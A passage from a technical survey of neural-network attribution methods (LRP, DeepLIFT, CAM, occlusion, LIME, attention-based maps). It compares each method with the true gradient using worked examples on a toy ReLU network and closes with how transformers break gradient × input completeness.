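Zeiler and Fergus nevertheless used these pictures to improve a leading image classifier. They noticed artefacts in its second layer, traced them to the classifier's coarse sampling of the image, and raised its accuracy by using smaller, more closely spaced filters. They also slid a grey square over test images and found that a feature map's activity dropped sharply when the square covered the region DeconvNet had shown for it. This supports DeconvNet as a way to find what activates a feature map, which is a narrower task than explaining a classification.

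### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the class score itself and divides it among the inputs. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, introduced it to show the contributions of single pixels. Each unit has a share of the score, known as its relevance, which LRP divides among the units that feed it in proportion to what each one added to its input. Suppose unit j received z_j = Σ w_ji·x_i + b_j and has relevance R_j. The relevance of a unit i in the layer below is then

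R_i = Σ_j [ w_ji·x_i / (z_j + ε·sign(z_j)) ] · R_j

The small positive number ε keeps the denominator away from zero and gives the ε rule its name. For the toy network at (2, 1), with ε small enough to ignore, the computation runs as follows:

1. The class score is 3. To this h1 added 2·2 = 4 and h2 added −1, so their relevances are 4 and −1.
2. h1 received 2 from x1, 1 from x2 and −1 from its bias, which makes 2. Of its relevance of 4, x1 gets 4·2/2 = 4, x2 gets 4·1/2 = 2, and the bias takes −2.
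3. h2 received 2 from x1 and −1 from x2, which makes 1. Of its relevance of −1, x1 gets −2 and x2 gets 1.
4. In total x1 gets 4 − 2 = 2 and x2 gets 2 + 1 = 3.

*What is relevant in a text document?*, which applies LRP to text classifiers, calls the method's governing idea layer-wise conservation, meaning that the relevances in every layer should add up to the class score. In the toy network, they do so only if the −2 assigned to the bias is included. Koenen and Wright (2023), in *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight*, describe this as biases absorbing relevance.

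### The modified chain rule

Gradient × input gives the same result as LRP, (2, 3), and LRP assigns to the bias exactly the amount that gradient × input leaves out. Ancona and colleagues showed why the two results match even though the formula for LRP contains no derivative.

In the ordinary chain rule, each route from the input to the score contributes the product of its weights and of the slopes f′(z) at its nonlinear units. Ancona and colleagues still add up the routes but replace f′(z) with some other function g(z):

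∂ᵍS/∂x_i = Σ over routes (product of the weights) · (product of the g(z))

The modified chain rule backpropagates through the network as usual but replaces the derivative f′(z) of each nonlinearity with a chosen function g(z). Setting g = f′ gives the ordinary gradient. "Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks" proves that ε-LRP equals the network's input times the modified gradient with g(z) = f(z)/z, each unit's output divided by its total input z. The proof assumes that ε is negligible and works backward from the output layer.

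Let G_j be the modified gradient of the class score S with respect to the output x_j of unit j. The claim is that R_j = x_j·G_j for every unit.

1. At the top, the relevance is the class score S. The modified gradient of S with respect to itself is 1, so R = S·1 and the claim holds.
2. Suppose that it holds for every unit j in some layer. The LRP rule for a unit i in the layer below is R_i = Σ_j (w_ji·x_i / z_j)·R_j. Substituting R_j = x_j·G_j and x_j = f(z_j) gives R_i = x_i · Σ_j w_ji · [f(z_j)/z_j] · G_j.
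3. The sum in this expression is what the modified chain rule gives for G_i, so R_i = x_i·G_i.
4. Repeating steps 2 and 3 down to the input gives attributions of x_i·∂ᵍS/∂x_i.

For a ReLU, f(z)/z equals the slope of f, since it is z/z = 1 when z is positive and 0/z = 0 when z is negative. In a network whose only nonlinear units are ReLUs, ε-LRP therefore converges to gradient × input as ε goes to zero.

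Two groups had already proved this ReLU result in 2016. Shrikumar and colleagues followed the relevance down through two layers and showed that each activation in between cancels, because it appears once in a numerator and once in a denominator. They also pointed out that gradient × input needs no ε, because it doesn't divide by anything. Kindermans, Müller and colleagues (2016), in *Investigating the influence of noise and distractors*, gave a proof by induction that covers max-pooling and treats each bias as the weight on a constant input of 1. Ancona and colleagues added the general form for other nonlinear units, which also lets one run ε-LRP in standard software by overriding the slope of those units with a five-line function.

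The equivalence with gradient × input helps explain why LRP maps can look sharp. Kindermans and colleagues trained a small ReLU network on handwritten digits and compared maps as they added noise to the images. The LRP map was very crisp on clean digits, partly because the images had a black background, which gradient × input gives no attribution. As the noise increased, the LRP map got worse. The plain gradient map was noisier to begin with but stayed fairly stable.

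Other nonlinear units break the equivalence. The sigmoid, f(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), outputs 0.5 when its input is 0. At z = 0.01 it outputs 0.5025, so the factor LRP uses in place of the slope, f(z)/z, is about 50, whereas the true slope is 0.25. At z = −0.01 the output is still close to 0.5, but the factor is about −50.

The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, has the same S-shape but passes through zero, which prevents this. For such a function, f(z)/z is the average slope between 0 and z, and it approaches the true slope as z approaches 0. The average slope can even improve on the true slope where the function is nearly flat. At z = 2, the slope of tanh is only 0.07, but its average slope is 0.48, so the unit still gets credit for the rise in its output between 0 and 2.

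Ancona and colleagues saw the difference in digit classifiers, where ε-LRP failed to produce meaningful maps for networks with sigmoids or softplus (a smoothed ReLU that outputs 0.69 at zero). They suspect that the very large factors concentrate the attributions on a few pixels. They don't claim that gradient-based methods are better in general, and they note that other researchers have obtained interesting results from LRP on recurrent text classifiers by adjusting its rules and avoiding the activation functions that cause this problem.

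### DeepLIFT

DeepLIFT, which Shrikumar and colleagues introduced in 2016, avoids the sigmoid problem by comparing the input with a baseline. It runs the network on both and records what every unit received and produced each time. If a nonlinear unit received z̄ for the baseline and z for the input, the Rescale rule replaces its slope with

g(z) = (f(z) − f(z̄)) / (z − z̄)

The substitute for each unit's derivative is the change in the unit's output divided by the change in its input. A backward pass with these substitutes, multiplied by x_i − x̄_i, gives the attributions. For a sigmoid with z̄ = 0 and z = 0.01, the offset of 0.5 cancels and the substitute is 0.25, which matches the sigmoid's slope near 0.

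In the toy network with baseline (0, 0), h1 receives −1 at the baseline and 2 at the input, and its output rises from 0 to 2. Its substitute slope is therefore 2/3. h2 receives 0 and then 1 and outputs the same numbers, so its substitute is 1. The modified gradient is

- for x1: 2·(2/3)·1 + (−1)·1·1 = 1/3
- for x2: 2·(2/3)·1 + (−1)·1·(−1) = 7/3

Multiplying by the input (2, 1) gives (2/3, 7/3), which adds up to the score of 3. Koenen and Wright explain that subtracting the baseline cancels the biases, so the biases receive none of the score. Ancona and colleagues show that DeepLIFT and ε-LRP give the same result when the baseline is zero, there are no biases, and the nonlinear units output 0 for an input of 0. The two methods differ here because h1 has a bias of −1.

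DeepLIFT compares a unit's activation on the input with its activation on a baseline, so it can give credit for a unit that outputs zero on the input. In an example from Shrikumar and colleagues, a ReLU outputs 2 at the baseline and 0 at the input, which lowers the network's output from 0.5 to 0.1. The gradient is zero because the ReLU is off, but DeepLIFT assigns a third of the drop to one input variable and two thirds to the other. DeepLIFT also found both patterns in the DNA sequences where gradient × input missed the GATA pattern.

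Integrated Gradients also gives (2/3, 7/3) for the toy network. With one hidden layer, each unit's input changes at a steady rate along the straight line from the baseline, so the unit's average slope is the ratio that Rescale uses. In a deeper network, the inputs to later units don't change at a steady rate, and the average of a product of slopes is generally not the product of their averages. DeepLIFT then only approximates Integrated Gradients, but it takes little compute because it needs a single backward pass.

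Ancona and colleagues tested how well DeepLIFT approximates Integrated Gradients. They removed random sets of features, 100 for each set size, and measured how well the summed attributions of the removed features predicted the change in the class score. The two methods gave very similar results on most tasks, especially with simple models. The exception was a recurrent network that classified film reviews and contained gates, which multiply two activations.

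Ancona and colleagues illustrate the problem with the function ReLU(x1 − 1)·ReLU(x2). The output is 4 at (3, 2) and 0 at the baseline (0, 0), so the attributions should sum to 4. Applying Rescale at the ReLUs but keeping the ordinary gradient of the product gives each input 4, for a total of 8. The 2016 version of DeepLIFT had a rule for products that would have given each input 2. The failure therefore comes from the version of DeepLIFT they analysed, not from comparing with a baseline.

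### Positive-only rules and deep Taylor decomposition

LRP has many other rules. One of the most widely used is the z+ rule, which divides each unit's relevance only among the inputs that pushed it up:

R_i = Σ_j [ w⁺_ji·x_i / Σ_k w⁺_jk·x_k ] · R_j

Here w⁺ is the weight if it is positive and 0 otherwise, and the inputs are assumed to be zero or more, as they are after a ReLU. In the toy network, h1 raised the class score and h2 lowered it, so h1 gets all 3 points. Both inputs raised h1, x1 by 2 and x2 by 1, so the result is (2, 1). The gradient (1, 3) and ε-LRP (2, 3) both rank x2 first, but the z+ rule ranks x1 first. The z+ rule treats negative weights as zero, which changes the linear layers as well as the ReLUs, so it doesn't reduce to gradient × input even in a ReLU network.

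*When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2020) describes a family of rules that includes the z+ rule. Each rule multiplies the positive shares by α and the negative shares by β, with α − β = 1. The z+ rule has α = 1 and β = 0. Another common choice, α = 2 and β = 1, gives (2, 7) for the toy network, with −6 going to the bias. Both sets of attributions add up to 3, including the bias, but they rank the inputs in opposite orders.

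A theory that could justify one rule over another would therefore be valuable. *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* (2015) offers one. Its starting point is the linear approximation of a function around some other point x̃:

f(x) ≈ f(x̃) + Σ_i (slope for x_i at x̃) · (x_i − x̃_i)

If f(x̃) = 0, then x̃ is a root point, and the products in the sum divide the whole output among the inputs. A root point for a whole network can be hard to find, and it may differ imperceptibly from the image. Deep Taylor decomposition therefore makes a separate Taylor approximation for each unit and passes the results down from layer to layer.

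Even a single unit has many root points. For example, h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) equals 2 at (2, 1) and reaches zero everywhere on the line x1 + x2 = 1. Choosing the nearest point on that line, (1, 0), gives contributions of 1 and 1. This choice leads to the w² rule, under which each input's share is proportional to its squared weight. Choosing the point reached by moving from (2, 1) towards the origin, (2/3, 1/3), gives contributions of 4/3 and 2/3 and corresponds to the z+ rule.

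Kindermans and colleagues argue that each choice of root point implies an assumption about where the signal is in the data. To adapt their argument to a small case, suppose x1 contains a signal plus interference and x2 contains only the interference. A classifier can recover the signal by computing x1 − x2, which gives x2 a weight of −1 even though x2 contains no signal. Kindermans and colleagues propose a rule that learns the direction of the signal from the data, and this rule would leave x2 out. But the classifier uses x2, so a map meant to describe the classifier should include it.

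Sixt and Landgraf (2022), in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, examined the theory itself and found that it gives too little guidance. The main idea is visible in a single unit of a ReLU network, where the slope s is constant near the input. If a is the unit's input and ã its root point, the relevance passed down is

R(a) = s · (a − ã)

Continuing to the layer below requires the slope of R with respect to a. If the root point doesn't move when a changes slightly, that slope is s, the ordinary slope. If this holds in every layer, the ordinary slopes multiply as in backpropagation, and the result is the true gradient times x − x̃. If the root point is also zero and no relevance remains at that point, deep Taylor decomposition is equivalent to gradient × input.

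If the root point moves with the input, the slope of R is s·(1 − dã/da). The theory places almost no restriction on dã/da, so choosing how the root point moves can produce almost any map. The z+ rule is an example of this case, since its root points depend on the input. Sixt and Landgraf's result therefore removes much of the theoretical reason for preferring the z+ rule to other rules, though it doesn't reduce the z+ rule to gradient × input.

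They also found that the root points used in practice violate the theory's conditions. The linear approximation is exact only if the root point lies in the region around the input where the network is linear. They tested 1,000 inputs on a random three-layer network. Under the γ rule, a variant that favours positive contributions, only 38.7% of the root points had the same gradient as the input, when all should have. The network was small and untrained, but one counterexample is enough to refute a general claim, and deeper networks have many more linear regions.

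In practice, users choose the rules. Montavon and colleagues (2019), in an overview of LRP that Sixt and Landgraf quote, advise users to inspect the network's layers and "ask the human what kind of explanation is most understandable for him". This advice is reasonable for making a readable picture, but it leads users to choose rules for plausibility rather than faithfulness.

### Implementation invariance and stability

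For the same network, input and class score, the backward passes give quite different maps:

| Method | What happens at a ReLU | Map at (2, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Passes the signal if the unit is on | (1, 3) |
| Guided backpropagation | Passes the signal if the unit is on and the signal is positive | (2, 2) |
| ε-LRP | Slope is f(z)/z | (2, 3) |
| DeepLIFT, baseline (0, 0) | Slope is the change in output over the change in input | (2/3, 7/3) |
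| z+ rule | Relevance goes only to inputs that raised the unit | (2, 1) |

One way to judge substituted rules is by implementation invariance, the axiom that networks that compute the same function should get the same attributions. The gradient satisfies this axiom because the chain rule gives the same derivatives for a function however the layers that compute it are arranged. When a method replaces some layers' derivatives with other rules, the product along a path through the network may no longer be a derivative, and the attributions can then depend on how the layers are arranged.

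For example, two networks can compute the function f = x1 differently when inputs are never negative. One computes it directly, and the other computes ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(x2), where x2 cancels. At (1, 1), gradient × input gives (1, 0) for both networks. Guided backpropagation gives (1, 0) for the direct network but (1, 1) for the other, because it blocks the negative signal that would have cancelled x2. The z+ rule gives (1, 0) for the direct network and (1/2, 1/2) for the other, so x2 gets half the credit for a score it doesn't affect.

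DeepLIFT can fail too, though less severely. These two networks, adapted from an example by Sundararajan and colleagues, have the same output for every input:

A = ReLU(ReLU(x1) − 1 − ReLU(x2))
B = ReLU(ReLU(x1 − 1) − ReLU(x2))

At (3, 1), with baseline (0, 0), both output 1. The Rescale rule gives (1.5, −0.5) for A and (2, −1) for B. In A, the outer ReLU is flat for part of the way from the baseline, which halves the attributions of both inputs. In B, the flat part is in a ReLU that receives only x1, so it lowers only x1's attribution. More generally, as Ancona and colleagues note, the chain rule does not hold for average gradients. Integrated Gradients averages the gradient of the whole function and gives (1.5, −0.5) for both. In ReLU networks, ε-LRP is gradient × input, so it also gives the same attributions to networks that compute the same function.

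Some explanations may not need to satisfy this requirement. If faithfulness means describing the model's reasoning process, two networks that compute the same output in different ways might need different explanations. That argument is weak for A and B, which differ only in where they subtract a constant.

Stability is a better reason for giving up the true gradient. Sixt and Landgraf report that defenders of deep Taylor decomposition consider a network's output generally accurate but its gradient noisy, and so want explanations to rest on something steadier. In the toy network, for example, lowering x1 from 1.05 to 0.95 with x2 fixed at 1 turns off the second ReLU but changes the score only from 2.05 to 1.90. Gradient × input jumps from (1.05, 3.00) to (1.90, 2.00), while the z+ rule moves only from (1.05, 1.00) to (0.93, 0.97).

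Sixt and Landgraf reply that the theory doesn't guarantee this stability. It allows root points to jump from one linear region to the next, and if they are constant within each region, the result is the noisy gradient again. The stability therefore comes from particular rules such as z+, which produce it by ignoring negative evidence. Maps can also be too stable, and Sixt and colleagues found that z+ can produce almost the same map whichever class it is supposed to explain.

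## Where does the line between explicit and implicit use run?

LRP and guided backpropagation resemble backpropagation, but some methods can produce a gradient without a backward pass. CAM takes weights from a network's last layer, while occlusion and LIME only feed altered inputs to the model and record its outputs.

### CAM

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, introduced class activation mapping, or CAM, which Grad-CAM later generalised. It needs a network that ends in a particular way. After the last convolutional layer, the network averages each feature map over all its positions (global average pooling), and a linear layer turns these averages into class scores. If A^k_ij is the activation of channel k at position (i, j), Z is the number of positions and w_k is the weight from channel k to the class, then

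F_k = (1/Z) · Σ A^k_ij
S = Σ w_k · F_k

CAM multiplies each feature map by its weight and adds up the results, so the saliency map at position (i, j) is Σ w_k · A^k_ij. This takes one forward pass, and the formula contains no derivative.

Grad-CAM computes its weights by averaging slopes. In a network of this type, the slopes are easy to find:

1. If one activation A^k_ij rises by a small amount, the average F_k rises by 1/Z of that amount.
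2. The score S rises by w_k times the rise in F_k, so the slope of S with respect to A^k_ij is w_k/Z at every position.
3. Grad-CAM averages these slopes over the Z positions. They are all equal, so the average is also w_k/Z.

Suppose a channel has four positions and a weight of 3. Raising one activation by 0.4 raises the average by 0.1 and the score by 0.3, so the slope is 3/4. Grad-CAM's weights are therefore CAM's weights divided by Z, the number of positions. Since Z is the same for every channel, it changes only the map's overall brightness, and rescaling the map for display removes that difference, as Selvaraju and colleagues note in their proof. Zhou and colleagues' formula adds up the activations without dividing by Z, so the two sets of weights are identical. In that case, the values in the CAM map also add up to the class score, so CAM is gradient × input with the last feature maps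 as the input. The only remaining difference is Grad-CAM's final ReLU, which removes negative values.

CAM works because everything after the feature maps is linear, and the weights of a linear function are its slopes. (Not all numbers from a forward pass are slopes. For example, a transformer's attention weights are not derivatives of the class score.) If fully connected layers with ReLUs come after the feature maps, there is no single weight to read off. Zhou and colleagues had to remove such layers from VGG and retrain it, which raised its classification error from 31.2% to 33.4%. Grad-CAM computes the derivative instead, which avoids the retraining and the added error.

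### Occlusion

Zeiler and Fergus's sliding grey square was an early form of occlusion. The simplest version sets one feature at a time to zero and records how far the score falls:

a_i = f(x) − f(x with x_i = 0)

Ancona and colleagues rewrite this difference as an integral of slopes:

a_i = x_i · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂x_i (x with x_i replaced by α·x_i) dα

By the fundamental theorem of calculus, a feature's occlusion score (the drop in output when the feature is set to zero) equals its value times the average slope as it goes from zero to that value while the other features stay fixed. Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline also multiplies the feature's value by an average slope, but it moves all the features together.

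In the toy network at (2, 1), occlusion gives (3, 3). With x2 held at 1, as x1 goes from 0 to 2, the slope is 2 over the first half, where only the first ReLU is on, and 1 over the second half, where both are on. The average slope is 1.5, so x1 gets 1.5·2 = 3. With x1 held at 2, the slope with respect to x2 is 3 all the way from 0 to 1, so x2 gets 3·1 = 3. Gradient × input gives the same result for x2, where the slope is constant, but gives 2 for x1 because it uses only the final slope of 1. The two occlusion attributions add up to 6, twice the score, because removing either input alone brings the score down to 0.

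Occluding a patch of pixels follows the same formula, except that all the pixels in the patch fade together. If the patch covers the whole image, the drop in the score equals the sum of the Integrated Gradients attributions for a baseline of the patch's colour. Patch size matters a lot in practice. Ancona and colleagues found that only the larger patches produced maps that focused on the main subject. Selvaraju and colleagues tried squares from 10 to 90 pixels wide and settled on 35 as a compromise between sharpness and smoothness.

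### LIME

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) alters many features at once and uses regression to separate their effects. Garreau and Mardaoui (2021), in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*, describe the version for images:

1. Divide the image into superpixels, which are small patches of similar colour.
2. Make new images, 1,000 by default, by switching off each superpixel with probability 1/2. A superpixel that is off shows only its average colour.
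3. Run the model on each new image.
4. Fit a linear model that predicts the output from which superpixels are on, giving more weight to images with fewer superpixels off. The coefficients are the attributions.

The toy network's two inputs have four on-off combinations. With zero as the replacement value, the score is 3 when both inputs are on and 0 otherwise. If all four combinations have equal weight, the regression gives (1.5, 1.5), which is also the Shapley value. But LIME's default weighting for images gives the combination with both inputs off a weight of about 0.0003, so it barely affects the fit. The plane through the other three points has slopes (3, 3), as in occlusion, so the weighting alone can double the attributions.

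Garreau and Mardaoui prove that the weighting makes no difference for a linear model. With enough samples and no penalty on large coefficients (regularisation), each pixel contributes its weight in the model times the difference between its value and the replacement colour, and a superpixel's attribution is the sum of these contributions. This is gradient × (input − baseline), summed over the superpixel. A deep network isn't linear, so they approximate it by a linear function whose weights are the average gradients between the altered image and the original. Applying the same result to this function gives Integrated Gradients, again summed over each superpixel.

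They tested the approximation by comparing the five highest-scoring superpixels under each method for 1,000 images per dataset, dividing the number of superpixels on both lists by the number on either. This ratio was 0.99 for a network with one hidden layer and 0.71 to 0.81 for deeper networks on the same small images. For three standard networks on ordinary photographs, it was 0.35 to 0.43, or two or three shared superpixels out of five, compared with about 0.05 by chance. The coefficients were quite different even where the rankings overlapped. The link to Integrated Gradients therefore holds only loosely for the networks people want to explain.

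In *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021) introduce C-LIME, a variant of LIME that adds Gaussian noise to the features instead of switching them on and off, and fits an ordinary linear regression to the outputs. They prove that its coefficients equal SmoothGrad's attributions in expectation, so the two agree as the number of samples grows.

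The reason is easiest to see with a single feature. Let p(a) be the Gaussian density centred on the input x, with variance σ². Its slope is p′(a) = −(a − x)/σ² · p(a). Integration by parts moves the derivative from the model to the density:

∫ f′(a)·p(a) da = −∫ f(a)·p′(a) da = (1/σ²) · ∫ (a − x)·f(a)·p(a) da

The left side is the average slope, which SmoothGrad computes. The right side is the covariance between input and output divided by the variance of the input, which is the formula for a regression coefficient. In the toy network at (1.05, 1), C-LIME with σ = 0.1 must therefore converge to SmoothGrad's (1.36, 2.64), although it uses only the network's outputs.

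The proof requires continuous features, the same Gaussian noise in both methods, and a linear fit without sample weights or regularisation. Of these, standard LIME has only the linear fit. In experiments on small networks with 2 to 15 input features, Agarwal and colleagues found that about 100 samples were enough for the two methods to agree closely. In their theory, the number of samples needed grows with the logarithm of the number of features for SmoothGrad, but slightly faster than linearly for C-LIME. An unregularised regression also needs at least one query per coefficient, which means more than 150,000 queries for a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, whereas SmoothGrad takes about 50 backward passes.

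None of these links to gradients holds for a model whose output changes only in jumps. Garreau and Mardaoui give the example of a random forest (a collection of decision trees), whose gradient is zero almost everywhere. Integrated Gradients then gives zero for every pixel, while LIME still gives useful scores. They also analyse a detector that outputs 1 if every pixel of a certain shape is bright enough and 0 otherwise. If the shape lies in one superpixel, LIME correctly gives that superpixel a score of 1 and all others 0. So it would be wrong to call LIME or occlusion a gradient method without saying which model it explains.

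### One framework for eight methods

In *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022) treat eight methods as ways of approximating the model near an input with a linear function w·x. The methods differ in which altered inputs count as near and how they measure the approximation's error.

The plain gradient, SmoothGrad, gradient × input and Integrated Gradients set w to match the model's slopes. The vector with the smallest average squared distance to a set of vectors is their mean, so matching the slopes at many noisy copies of the input gives the mean gradient, which is SmoothGrad. As the noise shrinks to zero, SmoothGrad becomes the plain gradient. Replacing the noisy copies with copies scaled by a random factor between 0 and 1 gives Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline. As the range of factors narrows towards 1, Integrated Gradients becomes gradient × input.

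C-LIME, LIME and KernelSHAP (a regression weighted to return Shapley values) choose w to match the model's outputs. Occlusion only partly fits this description, because it matches the drop in the output after removing one feature. In this framework, explicit methods match slopes, while methods that only query the model match outputs.

That difference mattered less than the kind of alteration. Han and colleagues explained 100 predictions of a small network that estimates life expectancy from data about countries. The plain gradient and SmoothGrad gave similar attributions, while Integrated Gradients and gradient × input were closer to LIME, KernelSHAP and occlusion than to those two. The input multiplier explains this grouping, since the plain gradient and SmoothGrad measure sensitivity and the other five methods measure contribution. The same split appeared when Han and colleagues altered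 the lowest-scoring features and checked whether the prediction stayed the same. The contribution methods did best when those features were set to zero, and the sensitivity methods did best when noise was added. Han and colleagues also prove that no linear explanation of a nonlinear model can be accurate for every choice of nearby inputs.

Han and colleagues' advice on choosing a method is less convincing. They want an explanation of a linear model to return the model's weights, so they recommend the plain gradient, SmoothGrad or C-LIME for continuous data. In the example of the two investments, these methods return the slopes. Han and colleagues would say that a method returning the contributions had failed to recover the model, but an investor who wants to know where the money came from needs the contributions.

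The framework excludes LRP, DeepLIFT, DeconvNet and guided backpropagation for lacking implementation invariance. However, ε-LRP in a ReLU network is the same as gradient × input, one of the eight methods the framework includes.

### Where different authors draw the line

Ancona and colleagues call ε-LRP and DeepLIFT gradient-based because backpropagation with altered slopes can compute both. They apply the term to ε-LRP only when the network uses certain nonlinear units, such as ReLU and tanh. They class occlusion as a perturbation method because it alters the input and runs the model forward, even though they also write it as an average slope.

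*Robust Explainability* (Nielsen, Dera and colleagues, 2021) classifies methods by what the backward pass carries. Because LRP and DeepLIFT pass down shares of the output, the paper lists them under "attribution propagation" and says that they don't strictly use gradients. It lists DeconvNet and guided backpropagation under gradients, although in a ReLU network these depart from the true derivative and ε-LRP doesn't. It also describes DeepLIFT's Rescale rule as equivalent to gradient × input, but the toy network shows that this isn't true in general.

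In their overview, Wang and colleagues place LRP among decomposition methods, which they separate from gradient methods. They later discuss ε-LRP under gradient × input, however, because of the equivalence between the two.

The label "gradient-free" can be just as unreliable. In *Understanding Convolutional Neural Networks from Excitations*, Ying, Li and colleagues (2022) present a method they call gradient-independent. They argue that gradients misstate importance in nonlinear functions. For z = t² + k³ at t = 2 and k = 3, the slopes are 4 and 27, but z can also be written as 2·t + 9·k, with coefficients 2 and 9. So their method replaces each nonlinear unit with its output divided by its input. This is the same ratio as in ε-LRP, and for a ReLU it is the true slope. They then track positive and negative influences separately, which changes the map. But for the toy network, adding the two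 sets of coefficients gives (1, 3), the plain gradient.

Sarpong and Commey compare methods by how they define a feature's absence, the baseline, the path from the baseline to the input, the altered inputs they sample, and the quantity they conserve in the backward pass, rather than by their use of gradients. In their example, f = x1·x2 at (1, 1), Integrated Gradients gives (1/2, 1/2) with a baseline of (0, 0) and (0, 1) with a baseline of (1, 0). Both calculations use true derivatives, so knowing that a method is "gradient-based" is not enough to predict which answer it will give.

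Ancona and colleagues' approach is the most useful for predicting what a map will show, because it compares the numbers a method produces rather than how it produces them. The table follows this approach. "Yes" in the second column means explicit use. For the other methods, the fourth column gives the conditions under which implicit use becomes exact. The toy results are for the input (2, 1), with zero as the baseline or replacement value where a method needs one.

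| Method | True derivative in formula? | What stands in for it | When it equals a true gradient | Model access | Toy result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Yes | – | Always | Backward pass | (1, 3) |
| Gradient × input | Yes | – | Always, times the input | Backward pass | (2, 3) |
| FullGrad (decomposition) | Yes | – | Always, times the input or bias | Backward pass, biases | (2, 3), bias −2 |
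| Integrated Gradients | Yes, averaged over a path | – | Constant slopes on the path; times input minus baseline | Many backward passes | (2/3, 7/3) |
| SmoothGrad | Yes, averaged over noise | – | As the noise shrinks to zero | Many backward passes | (1, 3) for σ = 0.1 |
| Grad-CAM | Yes, for feature maps | – | Weights are always average slopes | Feature maps, partial backward pass | No feature maps |
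| CAM | No | Last-layer weights | Always, up to a constant, for feature maps | Feature maps, last-layer weights | No feature maps |
| DeconvNet | No | Blocks negative signals at ReLUs | Each ReLU is on exactly when its signal is positive | Altered backward pass | (2, 2) |
| Guided backpropagation | No | Also blocks signals at inactive ReLUs | No active ReLU receives a negative signal | Altered backward pass | (2, 2) |
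| ε-LRP | No | Output over input of each unit | Only ReLUs, negligible ε; times the input | Altered backward pass | (2, 3) |
| LRP, z+ rule | No | Shares among positive contributions | Only ReLUs, no biases or negative weights; times the input | Altered backward pass | (2, 1) |
| DeepLIFT (Rescale) | No | Change in output over change in input of each unit | Every unit linear between baseline and input; times input minus baseline | Altered backward pass | (2/3, 7/3) |
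| Occlusion | No | Drop in score without the feature | Constant slope along that feature; times the input | Outputs only | (3, 3) |
| LIME | No | Regression on on-off inputs | Linear model; times input minus replacement | Outputs only | (3, 3) by default, (1.5, 1.5) with equal weights |
| KernelSHAP | No | Regression with Shapley weights | Linear model; times input minus replacement | Outputs only | (1.5, 1.5) |
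| C-LIME | No | Regression on noisy inputs | Equals SmoothGrad in expectation if the output has no jumps | Outputs only | (1, 3) for σ = 0.1 |

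## What changes when the model is a transformer?

In a ReLU network without biases, gradient × input adds up to the class score because doubling the input doubles the output. Doubling a transformer's input generally doesn't double its output, even without biases, because transformers multiply and divide quantities that all depend on the input. Gradient × input therefore generally doesn't add up to a transformer's class score.

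A transformer turns a text into a sequence of token embeddings, or an image into embeddings of its patches, and updates these vectors in a stack of blocks. In each block, attention heads move information between tokens, and a small fully connected network (the multilayer perceptron, or MLP) processes each token separately. Residual connections add each part's output to its input, and the running sum for each token is called the residual stream. Normalisation layers keep the vectors at a steady scale.

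### Attention weights as explanations

For each token j, an attention head computes a weighted average of vectors from all the tokens:

y_j = Σ_i p_ij · x_i, where p_ij = exp(q_ij) / Σ_k exp(q_kj)

The match score q_ij is the product of a "key" computed from token i and a "query" computed from token j. The softmax turns the scores into weights p_ij that add up to 1. (The vectors x_i also pass through a learned matrix, which is linear and makes no difference here.)

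Suppose each token is a single number, with x1 = 1 and x2 = 0. The match score is the token times a query of 1.1. The scores are then 1.1 and 0, so the attention weights are about 3/4 and 1/4, and the head outputs about 0.75.

Attention weights can be misleading as a saliency map, though many people display them as one. In this example, token 2 gets a quarter of the attention but contributes nothing, because its value is zero. *LIG* (Suzuki, Hino and Murata, 2026) cites earlier experiments in which attention weights correlated poorly with gradient-based importance and randomising them barely changed a model's accuracy. *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) notes that the weights are the same whichever output one wants to explain, and that they leave out the MLPs, where language models store much of their factual knowledge.

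A method called attention rollout combines the weights of all the layers. It averages the heads in each block, adds the identity matrix to represent the residual connection, and multiplies the resulting matrices. The map still doesn't depend on the class. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, used gradients to make it do so:

1. Compute the gradient of the class score with respect to every attention weight, and the relevance that a version of LRP assigns to the same weight.
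2. Multiply the two, set negative products to zero, and average over the heads.
3. Add the identity matrix and multiply the matrices of all the blocks, as in rollout.
4. Read off the row for the special token from which the model makes its classification.

Chefer and colleagues' relevance scores cover all the attention layers, whereas *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) had used LRP only to rank the heads within a layer. On film reviews, they found that their maps matched the passages people had marked as reasons better than rollout or raw attention did. This is evidence that the maps are plausible, but it doesn't show that they are faithful to the model.

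Achtibat and colleagues object that the product in step 2 approximates a squared relevance, so the scores no longer represent shares of the output. The map also can't show evidence against a class. A later version from Chefer's group drops the relevance and multiplies each attention weight by its gradient. This is gradient × input with the attention weights as the input.

### Where gradient × input loses the total

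*XAI for Transformers* (Ali, Schnake and colleagues, 2022) identifies which parts of a transformer stop gradient × input from being complete. It treats gradient × input as a form of LRP and checks, for each component, whether the attributions at its input add up to those at its output.

Attention heads fail this test because the weights depend on the input. In the example, raising x1 has two effects. It raises the number being averaged, and it raises the match score, which gives that number more weight. If the class score is the head's output, gradient × input gives token 1 an attribution of 0.75 for the first effect and 0.21 for the second. The query also gets 0.21, because raising it shifts weight towards token 1. The attributions add up to 1.16, but the output is 0.75.

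Ali and colleagues prove the general result:

total at the input = total at the output + 2 · Σ_j Cov_j(q, x) · ∂f/∂y_j

The attention-weighted covariance measures whether the head gives higher match scores to tokens with larger values. It appears twice because the match score depends on both the key and the query. It is unlikely to be zero, since the head computes match scores from the same vectors it averages.

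Normalisation has a more drastic effect. Apart from learned constants, a LayerNorm layer computes

y_i = (x_i − mean) / √(ε + Var)

where the variance Var is taken over the numbers in the vector and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. With gradient × input, the share of the total that survives the backward pass is

1 − Var / (ε + Var)

For Var = 1 and ε = 0.00001, this is about 0.00001, so 99.999% of the total disappears in a single layer.

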